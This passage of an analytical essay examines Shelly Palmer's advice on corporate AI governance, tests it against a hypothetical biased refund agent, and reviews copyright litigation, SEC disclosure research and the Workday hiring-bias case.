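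These decisions support the lineage half of Palmer's rule more than the consent half. None of them required Anthropic to get authors' consent before training on books it had lawfully bought. But where the books came from made a difference of $1.5 billion. A developer with no record of its sources can't tell whether it acquired its data lawfully, so a risk manager would start with lineage.

The largest test is still pending before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing a dozen or more combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. He has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The plaintiffs' supporters include writers' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, while OpenAI's include library associations and the Electronic Frontier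 Foundation. The US government also backs OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), and the publishers say that 10.8 million works are at stake. At Anthropic's $3,000 per work, that would come to $32.4 billion, but this is only a rough guide to the scale because Anthropic was paying for piracy.

Even a complete victory for OpenAI would not resolve Palmer's other concern. The suits are about whether OpenAI needed permission from a text's copyright owner, who is the author or, for a news story by a staff reporter, usually the publisher. The patient or the neighbour described in the text usually owns no copyright in it, and only a privacy law of the kind Palmer opposed in 2010 would give her a say in its use.

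## How would he have companies govern AI, and is risk management enough?

While courts and legislatures argue over copyright and privacy, companies have to set their own rules for AI. Palmer's three essays on this, written between March 2024 and May 2025, are the closest he comes to a system.

In March 2024, Palmer reviewed who was running AI inside companies and accepted that business units would keep innovating while head office was still writing the policy. This was realistic, since anyone with a phone could already use ChatGPT at work. But this approach also lets a marketing team release an AI system to customers before anyone has decided who should check it.

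A year later, Palmer was firmer. In *Why AI governance is now mission-critical*, a note introducing his April 2025 essay "Who Owns AI?", he told newsletter readers that governance may sound boring but is "not optional". In the essay, he proposes a steering committee, a centre of excellence, a review board and a chief AI officer. In companies that have all four, the committee usually sets priorities, the centre is a small team of specialists who help other departments, the board examines risky proposals, and the chief AI officer runs the programme. Palmer adds six operating principles, which cover fairness, privacy and other matters, and he makes each business unit responsible for the results of the AI it uses. That last rule may be the most useful, because it stops a sales director, for example, from blaming the IT department for a bad system.

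The May 2025 essay is about writing an AI manifesto, a statement of how a company intends to use AI. Palmer gives it five components and lists the possible consequences of failure, from shadow AI (staff use of AI tools that the employer has not approved) to legal damage. None of his six sample principles covers fairness or individual privacy. Although they are only samples, an executive in a hurry will copy them and end up with a weaker document than the framework Palmer had published a month earlier.

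### A refund agent goes through the framework

Suppose a retailer receives 40,000 refund requests a month and wants an AI agent to decide them. The agent would read each request, look up the order, and pay or refuse.

The head of customer service writes the proposal and, under Palmer's rule, will be responsible for the results. She picks a model from the company's approved list, which stops her team from pasting customers' details into unapproved chatbots. The agent will learn from two years of staff decisions, so someone then has to establish where those records came from and whether customers agreed to this use. Records that pass this check could still be a bad guide if staff were harder on some customers than on others.

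A scan then checks for personally identifiable information (PII), data that can be tied to a particular person. Refund requests contain a lot of it, including addresses, phone numbers and sometimes a medical reason for the return. The company can remove most of this from the training data, but the live agent needs a name and an order number to issue a refund, so a person has to decide which data the agent may access.

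For the bias test, experienced staff reread a sample of requests and decide which were valid. Suppose they find that the agent refuses 3 in 100 valid requests written in English and 9 in 100 written in Spanish. Palmer wants the company to test for bias, but he gives no threshold, so the review board cannot tell whether this result is a failure. If the board sets its limit after seeing the result, when the launch is already scheduled, it will be tempted to choose a limit high enough for the agent to pass.

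Palmer also wants a person to check the agent's work, but he doesn't say which decisions that person should review. The retailer will probably have the reviewer approve any refund over $500, because those could lose it money. That wouldn't protect customers whose valid requests the agent refuses unless the reviewer also read a sample of the refusals.

In Palmer's scheme, the company logs what the agent decides and why after launch, and eventually retires it. He doesn't say what should trigger retirement, and he says too little about who can stop a system in the meantime. Suppose the supplier updates the model and the agent starts wrongly refusing one request in ten. At about 1,300 requests a day, that affects 130 customers daily. If everyone waits three weeks for the next review board meeting, the total passes 2,700. The head of customer service could perhaps act sooner, but refusals help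 her meet her savings target.

Other advice is more specific about this. In *Chatbot-only governance is over*, written for BCS, the British professional body for computing, Holt recommends human approval gates and rapid shutdown mechanisms for agents. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) want companies to specify before launch what would make them withdraw a system. The retailer could, for example, require the duty manager to switch the agent off if refusals rise by half in a day.

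Palmer has a reason for leaving out the numbers. He told New Zealand's Institute of Directors that he wants each board to work out its own position, because banks, retailers and defence contractors face different risks (Prentice, 2026, *When AI can outthink the expert, who decides what's true?*). That is a fair reason to leave the bias limit to the retailer, but it doesn't explain why he says so little about the off switch, which all of these companies need.

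### Can a person check the answer?

Palmer increasingly emphasises human checks in his advice to boards. In 2026, the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American body for board members, published an interview with him, *Tech Futurist Shelly Palmer on the Value of Human Judgment*. Its introduction gives his view that boards will have to oversee the decisions AI informs more than the documents it produces, and that human judgement remains irreplaceable.

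But a story he told Prentice makes this harder to rely on. Palmer and some fellow musicians were arguing about harmony and asked several AI models. One gave an answer that none of them had seen before. They brought other professionals and academics into the discussion, about 40 people in all, but after two weeks they still could not tell whether the model had discovered something or made it up.

A refund is easier to check, since a supervisor can look up the order and see whether the parcel arrived. Her check is useful because this evidence doesn't come from the agent. A director who reads an AI's analysis of a merger may have no such evidence, and her signature would then record her approval without improving the decision. Palmer calls deciding whether to believe the model "the harder problem". He advises using the tools personally and finding people who can argue against what they produce.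 This will catch weak reasoning, but it may not show whether the analysis is right, just as 40 musicians argued for two weeks without settling the question about harmony.

Palmer calls an AI agent that does a worker's tasks a "synthetic employee", a useful reminder that an agent needs a manager and limits on what it may do. Similarly, Leigh-Ann Russell, chief information officer of the bank BNY, told Fortune (2026) that BNY onboards and continuously monitors its "digital employees", while its people remain accountable.

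The comparison with staff fails when something goes wrong. A clerk who refuses too many refunds may worry about her job, and a colleague at the next desk may notice. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. The retailer can't discipline its refund agent, and one faulty update affects every decision the agent makes. Russell's own standard is the rigour BNY applies to its technology, which is probably a better model than personnel management.

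### Transparency for whom?

For Palmer, transparency consists of logs, explainability and labels on AI-made content. Explainability means being able to say why the system produced a particular result. If the log shows that a customer returned a kettle after 34 days and the limit is 30, she can check the dates and dispute them. She couldn't do that if the retailer told her only that her request "did not meet our policy". The retailer also has to make sure that the recorded reason is the real one, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it made its decision.

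Logs mostly help the company and anyone who later investigates it, while labels are for the public. Palmer follows his own advice on labels by noting on his essays that he made them with the help of AI. Such a general note is honest, but readers can't tell from it which claims came from a model or whether anyone checked them.

### Why executives listen to risk

Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor who advises companies on AI ethics, makes the best case for Palmer's approach. He said on the podcast Pondering AI that executives associate "ethics" with do-gooders, but they already employ risk officers and accept that some risks are worth paying to avoid. Someone who talks about ethical risk can therefore use existing budgets and reporting lines.

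Blackman also thinks a manifesto can fail by being too vague. He considers most companies' value statements useless because they are so general that nobody could disagree, and says that even the Ku Klux Klan would sign a paper in favour of fairness. He would tie each value to things the company will always or never do. For example, a company could back "We value your privacy", which on its own commits it to nothing, with a promise never to sell customer data to a third party, which an auditor can check. Five values with five such rules each would give a company 25 checks. Palmer's sample principles would need similar rules before a company could use them to stop a bad system.

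Blackman sells this kind of advice, as Palmer does, so both have reason to favor an ethics that companies will buy. But Blackman talks about risk to get executives to pay attention to harms he thinks are wrong whether or not they threaten the company, and he ranks doing no harm above doing good. A company can easily go on talking about risk after it has forgotten his moral reason for doing so.

### Harm that costs the company nothing

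No one seems to have published criticism of Palmer's governance essays specifically. Katrina Ingram, who runs a Canadian AI ethics consultancy, supports risk management in general but warned on Pondering AI that it may barely account for harm to bystanders.

In the refund agent's case, suppose the retailer receives 3,000 valid requests in Spanish each month. The agent refuses 270 of them, but would refuse only 90 if it treated them like requests in English. At an average of $40, the extra 180 refusals save the retailer $7,200 a month, or $86,400 a year. Hardly anyone will sue over $40. A risk manager who looks only at the company's accounts would find that the bias makes money and that fixing it would mean paying for both the engineers and the extra refunds.

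Companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission give some evidence of which harms they treat as risks to themselves. Companies must disclose in these filings any risk that a reasonable investor would think important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk, either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the type of risk in 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

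In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, which no filing covered.

The record on discrimination is more encouraging for Palmer. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the relevant type of risk in 85 per cent of incidents involving discriminatory or toxic treatment of social groups, but since then they have failed to do so in only 3 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that people who suffer discrimination can complain or claim compensation, which makes the harm a cost for the company. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. A company may also have managed a risk that it never mentioned to investors.

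### What happens when enforcement weakens

If companies take discrimination seriously because someone can hold them liable for it, they have less reason to do so when the government stops trying to. American hiring law has been a test of this since 2025.

Much of the legal risk from biased software comes from the doctrine of disparate impact, which can make a selection method unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever the employer intended. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the doctrine to enforce civil rights law. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which polices job discrimination, had earlier supported a lawsuit over AI hiring tools by citing its own guidance on them. That guidance was later deleted.

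That lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, has continued without federal help. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday says its customers make the decisions, but the court accepted that a vendor can be liable as the employers' agent if they have handed it the job of rejecting candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reports. The case continued, and by June the judge had again refused to dismiss claims, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

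More than 15,000 people have now joined the collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break it up, and she will hear the motion on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these applicants. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case do not include it. Palmer warned about this kind of missing data in 2023, and here it may help Workday.

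States are also regulating AI in employment. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since January 2026 Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and that since October employers in Connecticut cannot use as a defence that software made the choice. In 2025, the law firm Fisher Phillips had predicted this pattern of fewer federal cases and more cases from states and private plaintiffs. A company's risk manager therefore still has reason to worry, though how much depends on where the company recruits.

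It also depends on whether anyone enforces the law. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a full year without an audit could cost an employer about $547,000. But Mills also reports that the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. If the chance of a fine were 1 per cent, the expected cost would be about $5,500, which may well be less than the price of an audit.

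### Rejecting a profitable system

Palmer's best reply is that a chief executive should reject a profitable system if it breaks one of the company's core principles. The company considers profit only if the system passes that test, so the decision no longer starts with a calculation of loss. A retailer with a rule against treating customers worse because of their language would have to fix the refund agent or switch it off, even though the bias earns $86,400 a year and nobody will sue.

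The reply depends on what the principles are, so the gap in the May 2025 manifesto is more serious than it first appears. A company that adopted only its six sample principles would have no principle of fairness for the refund agent to break. The April framework includes one but sets no threshold, so the head of customer service could still argue that 9 in 100 is fair enough. The reply also depends on the chief executive finding out about the difference. She will not reject a system over a difference nobody has measured, and the person best placed to measure it is also responsible for the savings.

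### Does governance of this kind reduce harm?

Nobody appears to have tested Palmer's framework, and the evidence on similar measures is thin. Mumtaz and colleagues examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Companies' own monitoring had caught only 24, and the rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. The European Union requires suppliers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after release. At least partial compliance with that rule was evident in 21 of the 24 incidents that companies caught, compared with only 24 of the other 456.

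The result is weaker evidence for monitoring than it looks, because it is partly circular. Mumtaz and colleagues treated the way an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so incidents that monitoring had caught were likely to score well. They also warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses problems that companies fix quietly. Above all, they measured traces of compliance in incident reports, so their sample included only cases where something had already gone wrong. To find out whether governance prevents harm, researchers would need to compare companies that have it with similar ones that don't, and count the people harmed by each.

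The evidence for making failures public is somewhat better. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies narrowed the gaps between groups in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. The retailer's equivalent would be to publish how often its agent refuses valid requests in each language, whereas Palmer would have it keep those figures in a log.
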